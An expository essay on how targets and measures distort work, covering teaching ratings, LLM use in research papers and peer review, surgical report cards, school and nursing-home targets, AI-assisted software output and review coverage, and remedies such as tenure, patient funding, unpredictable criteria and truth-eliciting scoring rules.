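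In introductory calculus, professors whose students did well in the course received better ratings, but their students tended to do worse in later courses. Less experienced professors raised grades in the current course, while more experienced and better qualified professors improved grades in later courses more. Perhaps the less experienced professors taught to the exam while the others taught a deeper understanding, or perhaps students who struggled in the first course learned to study harder.

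Michela Braga and colleagues found a similar pattern at a civilian university, Bocconi in Milan, where professors whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings. Older research was more favourable to ratings. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen put the average correlation between ratings and learning at 0.43. But Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalysed this literature in 2017 and found a correlation close to zero once they allowed for the small size of many studies and for students' prior ability.

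The studies disagree partly about what counts as learning. The older ones mostly used the final exam of the same course, and Carrell and West also found a positive relationship between ratings and that measure. A university can still use ratings to learn that a professor is rude, late or inaudible. But ratings are a poor basis for a bonus, because grades in later courses are closer to what the university wants and may be lower for students of highly rated professors.

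### Polish after language models

Sophisticated writing used to be weak evidence of careful research because it took time and skill. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make it easy to produce quickly. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with short professional writing tasks, in which access to ChatGPT cut the time people needed by 40 per cent and raised the rated quality of their writing by 18 per cent.

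Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for effects of LLM use on science in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. They detected LLM use from word patterns in abstracts, and compared authors who had started using LLMs with similar authors who hadn't. Adoption was associated with 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), 52.9 per cent more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The increase was especially large for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43.0 to 89.3 per cent depending on the archive. They probably gain more because many of them write in a second language.

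They also measured how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference.

The negative relationship may arise because authors with weak results let the LLM do more of the writing. If LLMs had simply given every author the same polish, an editor could learn nothing from complexity. The study can't establish the explanation about weak results, because authors chose whether to use LLMs and the detector misses text that authors have edited heavily. Kusumegi and colleagues also counted only publications up to June 2024, at most 18 months after the preprint, so some good papers still under review would have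 counted as unpublished.

Editors have seen some of the same changes. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* describes a study of 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. Submissions had risen by 42 per cent since the release of ChatGPT, while writing quality had fallen. The journal's editors report in *More Versus Better, Part III* that they rejected most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cautions that the study is observational and covers only one journal. Editors still seem able to recognise much of the weak work, but each rejection takes some of their time.

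Screening may be harder when authors use LLMs well. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, one editor said that conscientious authors were presenting their papers better, which made them harder to reject at first sight. Another had to invite about five people to get two reviews. These are anecdotes, but *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) notes that major publishers have recently reported submissions rising by around 20 per cent or more a year. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will pay more attention to authors' names and institutions, which would strengthen a bias reviewers already have.

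Reviewers use LLMs too. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews, by 0.25 points for papers without detected LLM use and by 0.63 points for LLM-assisted papers. A simpler explanation than favouritism for the larger gap is that LLM-assisted reviews tend to give middling scores, which raise LLM-assisted papers more because those papers score lower on average.

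Large language models may still have had little effect on science as a whole. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, but most other trends continued much as before. In computer science, the share of papers with a section on related work rose from 32 to 66 per cent over the period, and reference lists nearly doubled in length. Both trends began before ChatGPT and resemble the rise in r that Ellison found in economics. But introductions became much shorter, whereas in economics they had grown.

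These results are compatible with the reversal because Bekkerman and colleagues mostly measured averages. Polish can stop being a sign of good research even if the average paper's vocabulary and structure stay much the same. An editor who used to skim for careful writing would then have to read the argument.

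## What targets do in medicine, schools and other professions

Governments and employers have also set targets for surgeons, nursing homes, schoolteachers and factory workers. In several cases, researchers could compare what the target covered with what it left out.

If a state publishes the death rate among each heart surgeon's patients, a surgeon can improve her rate by operating better. She can also spend more time on the operations that count and less on the rest of her job, such as training junior colleagues (*shifting effort*). She can turn away the patients most likely to die (*selecting easier cases*). Or she can describe patients as sicker than they are, so that their deaths count less against her (*falsifying the record*).

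Shifted effort, selection and falsification all improve the measured result, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. To detect shifted effort, they need to measure the work the target left out. To detect selection, they have to follow all potential patients, including those the surgeon turned away. To detect falsification, they need a second record that the person being measured didn't write.

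Patient selection alone can change a surgeon's death rate a great deal. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1 per cent die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10 per cent die. Her overall death rate is 2.8 per cent. If she takes 95 healthier patients and 5 sicker ones the next year, it falls to about 1.5 per cent, although she is no better at surgery. If the 15 sicker patients she turned away each have a 20 per cent chance of dying without the operation, about three of them will die, compared with one or two if she had operated.

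### Surgeons and their patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates late that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, but a surgeon can see warning signs that don't appear in the records.

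Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) compared the two states with the rest of the country in *Is More Information Better?*, using records of older patients from 1987 to 1994. They followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon later operated. Hospitals have little chance to choose these patients because a heart attack is an emergency.

Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those elsewhere. The researchers measured illness by patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery. These costs fell by 4 to 5 per cent among bypass patients, with no such fall among heart attack patients. Bypass operations on heart attack patients increased, but only among those who hadn't been in hospital the year before.

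Sicker patients did worse. Among those who had been in hospital the year before their heart attack, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 per cent. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the increase was significant only under one of two assumptions about when the report cards took effect. Healthier patients had more operations but no measurable benefit.

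Earlier studies had credited the report cards with saving lives. Like those studies, Dranove and colleagues found that when they looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to which patients were chosen for surgery, and cite a survey in which 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

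The report cards had one good effect. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating difficult cases. The data cover at most the first four years, and the publicity may later have led weak surgeons to stop operating or hospitals to improve. Dranove and colleagues conclude that these report cards did harm in the short run, not that all report cards do. They suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, instead of only those who had an operation, so that hospitals could not improve their figures by refusing to operate.

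### Nursing homes and doctors' bonuses

In 2002 the US government began to publish selected quality measures for nursing homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. She found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other inputs, so they most likely redirected the care they were already giving. This is an example of the multitask problem in which the reward is publicity. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that non-profit homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones.

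Nursing homes also adjust to when they are judged. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that they responded strongly to a central inspection in several important areas, and that nearly all of these responses disappeared as soon as it was over. The ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, so a family could use them to choose between two homes. But they were a poor measure of the care residents received in an ordinary week, and would mislead a minister who wanted to know whether care was adequate.

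Some homes may have misreported their results. *Under pressure* (2019) examined inaccurate self-reporting by homes whose ratings were at stake. It has no direct evidence of false reports but describes them as a strong possibility.

Paying doctors for quality has sometimes changed very little. In "Can You Get What You Pay For?" (2010), Kathleen Mullen, Richard Frank and Meredith Rosenthal studied groups of doctors in California after insurers began to pay bonuses for certain kinds of care, such as cancer screening. They compared these doctors with groups in north-western states without such bonuses. Across both rewarded and unrewarded kinds of care, they found neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption.

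This suggests that the bonus did not lead doctors to neglect their other work. But we can't infer much from it about the effect of a stronger reward, because a bonus that barely changes the rewarded work gives doctors little reason to neglect the rest.

### Schools

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, American schools faced sanctions if too few of their pupils reached a fixed standard. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a teacher has time to raise one pupil's score by 5 points. The pass rate goes up if she helps a pupil who would have scored 57, but not if she helps one who would have scored 30 or 85.

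In "Left Behind by Design" (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared Chicago pupils who took a test after it began to count with similar pupils who took it when little depended on it. Reading and mathematics scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range, both after the 2002 reform and after a similar local one in 1996. The weakest pupils gained nothing, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The target's rules seem to have determined which children received extra help, although the researchers inferred this from scores and didn't observe lessons.

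The weakest pupils didn't get worse, so the reform may have done more good than harm. But it would have fallen short if its main purpose was to help struggling children. Counting each pupil's improvement would remove the extra reward for getting a pupil over the pass mark, although teachers could still prefer pupils whose scores were easier to raise.

Some Chicago teachers raised test scores by changing their pupils' answers. In "Rotten Apples" (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes with an unusually large rise in scores that disappeared the following year, and with suspicious patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers or getting hard questions right but easy ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of primary school classes each year, and that it became more common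 when incentives to raise scores grew slightly stronger. The method misses subtler cheating, such as allowing extra time.

The school system then retested pupils from selected classes under close supervision in 2002, which let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions. "Catching Cheating Teachers" (2003) reports that scores fell sharply in the classes they had suspected, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept most of their gains. The retest provided the independent record that the nursing home study lacked, and it also cleared teachers whose large gains might otherwise have looked suspicious.

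### Factories and civil servants

Factory work offers a cleaner test, because an employer can count both the items a worker makes and the defects in them. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* reports an experiment by Hong, Hossain and colleagues in which 126 workers in Chinese factories received a bonus for quantity but none for quality. The workers produced more, but quality fell.

The size of the effect depended on how the factory already paid its workers. Those on a flat wage increased their output a lot, and the quality of their work fell sharply. Those who already earned a set amount per item increased their output only slightly, with no effect on quality. They had presumably been working fast already, so the bonus gave them less incentive to speed up. A manager who tried the bonus only on the second group might wrongly conclude that it would not lower the quality of anyone's work.

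Civil servants usually have more varied duties, and it is harder to specify what they should do each day. Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger's "Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery" (2018) combines independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with surveys of the civil service organisations responsible for them. Completion rates were 18 per cent higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on staff autonomy, and 14 per cent lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring.

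Rasul and Rogger think that poorly aimed incentives may do harm when officials have many duties, some of which are hard to measure. They found a correlation between closer monitoring and worse project outcomes, but organisations may have monitored their staff more closely because their projects were in trouble. The correlation is also an average for one civil service, and some projects may still need monitoring, such as a road project where cement might be stolen if nobody checked.

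### When the neglected part improves

The most important evidence on the other side comes from government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. For "Teacher Performance Pay" (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman offered teachers in 200 randomly chosen schools bonuses if their pupils' average scores in mathematics and language improved, and compared these schools with 100 schools without bonuses. The bonuses depended on each teacher's own pupils in half of the 200 schools and on the whole school in the other half.

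After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. If scores are normally distributed, the mathematics gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Scores in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, also rose, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations.

These gains seem to have lasted. Muralidharan later followed pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the scheme. With individual bonuses, they scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies than pupils in the comparison schools. Bonuses that depended on the whole school had weaker effects.

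One reason may be that learning one subject helps with the others. A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook even if her teacher spends no extra time on science. In a factory, by contrast, hurrying doesn't improve the quality of a worker's next shirt.

Teachers in these schools also had unused time, so the extra effort didn't have to come from other subjects. They were absent about a quarter of the time. The bonus didn't improve their attendance, but teachers in bonus schools reported setting more homework and giving extra lessons outside normal hours. A worker who is already busy all day is more likely to take the extra effort from something else.

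The design also discouraged gaming. Bonuses depended on average improvement, so there was no pass mark to aim for. Outsiders ran the tests, which made it harder to change answers. Pupils in the bonus schools did better both on routine questions and on questions that tested whether they understood the ideas.

A similar experiment in Kenya suggests that spare capacity is not enough. In "Teacher Incentives" (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that bonuses raised scores on the exams used to calculate them but not on other tests. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but did not attend more often or set more homework, even though absence was also common there. The Kenyan exams may have been easier to prepare pupils for, although the two countries and schemes differed in many other ways.

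Rebitzer and Taylor note in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (2010) that critics of bonuses rely on workers' own motivation. It is easier to rely on that motivation in a committed professional than in a teacher who is often absent. The Indian result is therefore a strong argument for bonuses where workers do much less than they could, but a weaker one where they already work hard at duties nobody measures.

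In India, the researchers could also test the subjects that earned no bonus. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding two easy-to-judge tasks can improve two others that are also easy to judge, but not how the bonuses affected pupils' curiosity or confidence.

### Software written with AI tools

Many software companies now expect their engineers to produce more with AI tools, and often count *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The study describes a public goal and reports no bonus for reaching it.

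The company reached the target in the tenth month. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer's output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Output changed little when the officer announced the target. Each developer's output rose when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

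There is good evidence that the developers didn't simply inflate the count to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, though the longer changes may only be wordier code. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, which suggests they weren't picking easy work. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

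The target left out code review. Pull requests at the company roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half.

| Share of pull requests | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A colleague who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, so these figures measure visible scrutiny rather than how carefully colleagues read. The target may not have caused the decline. Even without the target, AI tools would have produced more code to review, and the company also chose to let AI approve some changes.

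The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reviewers who look less closely may notice fewer faults that need undoing, and neither measure would detect code that works now but is hard to modify later.

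They recommend targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. A coverage target alone would be easy to meet, since a manager who counts reviews would give a silent approval the same credit as an hour of careful reading.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra activity reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, ordered from the earliest stage of the work to the latest. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version of a program that people can use.

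| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | about 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates for each generation of tools. These come from partly different groups of developers, so no single group showed the full 180 per cent increase over working without AI. The developers also chose to adopt the tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* provides randomised evidence for autocomplete. It combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers and found a 26 per cent increase in completed tasks, with a wide margin of error.

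Demirer and colleagues think commits have risen much more than releases because people are still the bottleneck in later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, more code is worth little without more human effort to finish it. If both combined figures are right, developers now make a little over twice as many commits for each release (2.8 divided by 1.3). A manager who treated commits as output would therefore greatly overestimate what the tools had achieved, even if no developer gamed the target. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and put more resources into the later stages.

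Releases are a better proxy, but they vary in size and value. A developer who used to release a small update each month might now release a much larger one, and the count would stay the same. The study covers public projects, so it misses most software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new programs. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share with fewer than ten ratings in those three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

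Many of the additional apps may be poor, but good ones can also go unnoticed because people have limited time to find and try new apps. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart. Ratings and downloads also don't show how good the code itself is. A company could judge its AI-written code by recording how often it fails in use and how long other engineers take to change it, but most of that information would come long after the pull request had counted towards the target.

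## How institutions reward work they cannot measure

An employer who cannot measure the most important work well can still choose how much pay depends on the measures she has, how to divide duties, whom to hire and how long to wait before judging. She can also keep her criteria unpredictable, or pay experts so that they earn more by giving honest opinions. Universities, hospitals, armies and research funders have tried most of these remedies but have seldom tested whether they work.

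### Fixed pay and separate jobs

A fixed wage gives employees no financial reason either to neglect unmeasured duties or to work on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore looked at what an employer can control besides pay. She can forbid activities that compete for her employees' time and divide the duties differently.

Suppose an hour of an engineer's time is worth £80 to her employer, and t hours of private consulting a week are worth 100t − 5t² pounds to the engineer. She will consult until one more hour would bring in less than she could earn at work. If her job pays a commission of £70 an hour, she stops after 3 hours, which are worth an average of £85 each, more than the £80 her employer loses. If it pays £20, she stops after 8 hours, which are worth an average of only £60 each. The employer should therefore allow consulting at the higher commission and ban it at the lower one.

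The ban loses some value, since the first two hours of consulting are worth more than £80 each. But Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employers can enforce a ban more easily than a limit. For example, an office can forbid personal phone calls more easily than it can hold them to 2 per cent of the working day. They think a bureaucracy's rigid rules can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

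Universities don't fit this theory very well. A professor's salary depends only loosely on what she does in a given year, yet she has far more freedom than most employees. Perhaps the hope of promotion and a good reputation motivates her in place of a commission. It would also be hard to write a rule against distractions, because one of them may become her best project next year.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the duties. If an employer can divide many small tasks between two equally able people, their model implies that she should give one person the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. She can then offer a strong bonus for the measurable tasks without drawing effort away from the rest. The person with the hard-to-measure tasks should have weaker incentives and a lighter workload. For example, a school might pay tutors who drill arithmetic by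 results and give the teacher who leads discussions a fixed salary.

Some duties can't be split between workers. The person who sews a shirt controls both how fast and how carefully it is sewn. The model also leaves out the advantages of giving both jobs to one person. A teacher, for example, can notice during arithmetic practice what her pupils haven't understood. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model caricatures how employers group tasks into jobs.

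Separating the tasks protects the unmeasured work from the bonus, but whoever does that work must still want to do it well. Kreps (2016), in *Motivating Consummate Effort*, asked 124 executives on a Stanford course what best described the source of their staff's best work. Interesting work was the most common answer (41 per cent), followed by the organisation's success (24 per cent) and tangible rewards such as pay and promotion (21 per cent). Asked about their own best work, only 11 per cent chose tangible rewards. Kreps suspects that the executives were flattering themselves and underrating their staff. The survey measured opinions, not results, and 58 per cent of the executives still rated tangible rewards as at least very effective for their staff.

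### Professions and shared values

An organisation can choose people who already want to do the work well instead of measuring what they do. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) calls this *clan* control. Its main example is a large company's research laboratory. Managers can't write rules that lead to discoveries, and it may take fifty years to see what a discovery was worth. They therefore hire scientists whose long training has taught them to care about good research, and encourage rituals that reinforce this, such as tough seminars, society meetings and publishing in journals.

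Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans*, argues that a market can coordinate people with very different aims as long as everyone can see what each person has delivered. When performance is ambiguous, he argues, people have to share the same aims, because nobody can detect those who are pursuing different ones.

Akerlof and Kranton turned a similar idea into a model. In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005), an employee's utility is

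U = ln y − e + I − t·|e* − e|,

where y is her income and e her effort. I is the satisfaction she gets from belonging to a group, e* is the effort that the group considers right, and t is how much it bothers her to fall short of or exceed it. An insider identifies with the organisation and thinks she should work hard. An outsider thinks she should do as little as possible.

The employer sees only whether the result was good or bad, and pays more for a good one. Let hard work cost the employee Δe more than coasting and raise the probability of a good result by Δp. An insider will work hard if

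Δp · ln(good-result wage / bad-result wage) ≥ (1 − t)·Δe.

For an outsider, 1 + t replaces 1 − t. The table shows how much more the employer must pay after a good result when Δe = 0.2 and Δp = 0.4.

| Employee | Extra pay needed after a good result |
|---|---|
| Insider (t = 0.5) | 28% |
| No concern for norms (t = 0) | 65% |
| Outsider (t = 0.5) | 112% |

On a hard-to-judge task, the result is weak evidence of effort. If effort raises the probability of a good result by only 0.04 (Δp = 0.04), an employee with no concern for norms would work hard only if a good result paid about 148 times as much as a bad one, which no employer would offer. An insider with t = 1 would work hard for the same wage whatever the result.

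Creating insiders can take years. Akerlof and Kranton describe the US military academy at West Point, where new cadets have their heads shaved on the first day and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. Four years later, most are loyal officers. This is fairly easy for the army because cadets volunteer, find it hard to leave and live apart from civilians. Few companies have these advantages. Ouchi thought that clans cope badly with high turnover and with members from varied backgrounds, so he expected most organisations to rely on rules.

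Evaluation in a clan is slow and subtle, so Ouchi warned that a clan without strongly committed members can drift far off course before anyone corrects it. Even strong commitment may not help if the shared values are mistaken, as Akerlof alleges of economists' preference for technical problems. Alvesson, in *Transaction costs, clans and corporate culture*, objects that case studies point to mechanisms other than those in Ouchi's theory. Even where shared values and good work occur together, the values may not have caused the good work.

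A closed profession may also protect its members even when this harms the public. A public inquiry found in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. An anaesthetist had raised concerns for years. The inquiry blamed, among other things, a "club culture" in which a few senior people held too much power. The surgeons had the long training that clan control relies on. British hospitals later began to publish heart surgeons' death rates, which helps outsiders notice a bad unit, despite the drawbacks seen in New York.

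### Patient funding

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appoints biomedical researchers for several years at a time and usually renews the appointment at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, so researchers can switch to another line of work without asking permission. Ordinary NIH grants fund a particular project, typically for three to five years, and are hard to renew if the work has produced little.

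*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on NIH grants. The study gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

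The Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group and 96 per cent more hits, meaning papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. Their papers were therefore about 41 per cent more likely to be hits (1.96 divided by 1.39). They also published about a third more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment, and moved into new topics more often. This pattern is what one would expect from people who take bigger risks.

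It is less clear that patience was the cause. The institute didn't choose its investigators at random, and its reviewers may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. The institute also gave them more money, freedom and prestige, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of the longer horizon. More money could easily lead to more papers, though not obviously to more flops.

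Prestige could raise citations without any change in the research. In "Matthew: Effect or Fable?" (2014), Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found that a Hughes appointment increased citations to papers the scientist had already published, but the increase was small and short-lived. Fame therefore probably explains only a little of the difference in hits.

Azoulay and colleagues may be right about the cause, but they studied some of the best young biologists in the United States. A funder who supports someone with poor ideas for seven years gets poor research the whole time, whereas a funder who reviewed the work after three years would have found out then. Patient funding therefore depends on choosing the right people at the start, and it is hard to judge who they are.

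### Tenure, prizes and retrospective funding

A university that grants tenure judges a researcher once, usually after about six years, and then guarantees her job, so she can spend a decade on a question that may lead nowhere. H. Lorne Carmichael gave another reason for tenure in "Incentives in Academics: Why Is There Tenure?" (1988). Only the existing professors can tell which candidates are good. If they could lose their jobs to a brilliant newcomer, they would have a reason to recommend someone weaker. Tenure removes that reason by protecting their jobs.

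The obvious risk of tenure is that people stop working. "Tenure and research trajectories" (2025), by Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues, tracked more than 12,000 US academics in 15 disciplines. Publication rates rose sharply before tenure and peaked just before the decision. Afterward, they stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology but fell substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology. Researchers also produced more novel work after tenure, but fewer highly cited papers. These results are consistent with tenure both encouraging risk and reducing effort. But tenure may not have caused the changes, because age and experience change at the same time and tenure is not assigned at random.

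Institutions can award a prize even later, once experts largely agree that the work was important. But a distant and unlikely reward is worth little to someone deciding what to do today. If a researcher has a one in a thousand chance of winning £1 million in twenty years, and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the prize is worth about £377 to her now. It also doesn't pay for her laboratory in the meantime. Prizes probably have more effect through the prestige they give to a kind of work than through the money.

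Investors could pay for the laboratory if a funder credibly promised to reward useful work after the fact. An investor would pay the researcher up front in return for a share of the later reward, and would lose money if he wrongly predicted what the funder would value. Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has tried the retrospective part of this arrangement since 2021 by paying for software and services that had already proved useful to its users. Its founding idea is that people agree more easily about what was useful than about what will be useful.

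Assessing work after it is finished can still take a lot of effort. In Optimism's third round, volunteers had to assess several hundred projects. In the fourth, the organisers asked them to choose how much weight to give to various usage statistics instead. This saved the volunteers time but gave developers statistics they could try to raise.

### Unpredictable criteria

Students who don't know what an exam will cover have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended this kind of uncertainty for civil service tests in 1830. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes him and describes how some law schools gamed the ranking in the magazine *U.S. News* because they knew exactly how it was calculated. Some cut their full-time intake to raise students' median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their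 employment figures.

In one model, an employee divides his effort between two tasks. He knows which one is easier for him, but his employer doesn't, and she wants effort on both. If she announces how much each task counts, he concentrates on the easier one. If she says she will choose at random between two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, he has a reason to work on both.

Suppose a hospital manager can spend 10 hours a week on waiting times, infection control or both, and finds waiting times slightly easier. If every hour on either task earns one point towards her bonus, she spends all 10 on waiting times. Now suppose a coin toss at the end of the year will decide which task earns two points an hour, while the other earns none. If she works only on waiting times, she gets either 20 points a week or none. If she splits her time evenly, she is certain of 10. Both choices average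 10 points a week, so a manager who dislikes risk will move towards an even split.

A manager who doesn't mind risk will still work only on waiting times. One who does mind usually won't split her time exactly evenly, so her bonus remains uncertain and the hospital has to pay her more to accept the job. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme is better whenever the employee has no private knowledge about the tasks or isn't cautious enough to work on both, or whenever the employer doesn't much need a balance. Secrecy is better when, for example, the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when the employee is very cautious and the measures contain little noise.

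A more basic limit of unpredictability is that it can only encourage work the employer can measure. The hospital can toss a coin between waiting times and infections because it can measure both. If nobody can measure whether staff are kind to frightened patients, kindness can't be one of the criteria, and the coin toss gives staff no reason to be kind. Employees may also work out the criteria from past decisions. And an employer who chooses the criteria after seeing the results can pick whichever ones cost her least, so employees may stop trusting her promises of a bonus.

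### Rewarding honest opinions

If a funder pays experts for agreeing with the majority, those with unusual opinions have a reason to hide them, but if she pays everyone the same, nobody has a reason to think carefully. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring method for questions whose true answer nobody can look up. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

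Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores ln(x/y), where x is the share who gave it and y is the geometric mean of the predictions for it. Suppose 40 per cent of respondents call a paper important, but the mean prediction was 25 per cent. Calling it important then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. If the mean prediction for the other answer was 75 per cent, that answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, even though most people gave it. Respondents also receive points for accurate predictions, so they have a reason to predict carefully.

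The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that half of all papers are strong and half are ordinary, and that 40 per cent of readers find a strong paper important while 10 per cent find an ordinary one important. A reader who finds a paper important calculates that the probability it is strong is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. She therefore expects 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 per cent of readers to agree with her. A reader who finds it unimportant gives it a 40 per cent chance of being strong, and expects 22 per cent of readers to find it important.

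Readers who find the paper important know that the others will make lower predictions than they do, so they expect their answer to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else is honest, the expected scores are as follows.

| Reader's real opinion | If she answers "important" | If she answers "not important" |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Not important | −0.33 | 0.02 |

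Both kinds of reader do best by telling the truth. Those who find the paper important expect only 34 per cent to agree, but they still gain by saying it is important.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and those whose pay depended on the scores made fewer such claims. This suggests that the method works on people who can't do the calculation themselves. But the participants knew whether they recognised a name, whereas a reviewer may not have a settled opinion about a paper's importance.

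The assumptions are hard to meet. *Collective Revelation* explains that each person's opinion has to come from an independent random event, and that everyone has to know the probabilities of those events. Reviewers in the same field have often read the same blog post or heard the same talk, so their opinions may not be independent. Prelec's proof also assumes a very large number of respondents, while a grant panel may have three, though researchers have since designed versions for small groups.

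Collusion can defeat the method. Suppose that only 25 of 100 respondents really think a paper is important, and everyone predicts 25 per cent. Both answers would score zero. If 15 friends of the paper's author agree to call it important but still predict 25 per cent, the share rises to 40 per cent and they each score 0.47. The results would be the same if 40 people really thought the paper was important.

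The method gives respondents a reason to be honest, but it never compares their opinions with the truth, so it can also reward an error that many of them share. If 40 per cent of respondents sincerely overrate the paper because its author is famous, the answer "important" still scores 0.47.

The same predictions can sometimes reveal that a majority is wrong, as Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed in "A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" (2017). Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than people predicted. But this requires an informed minority who understand the common mistake, and there may be no such group when the question is which research programme will matter in thirty years.

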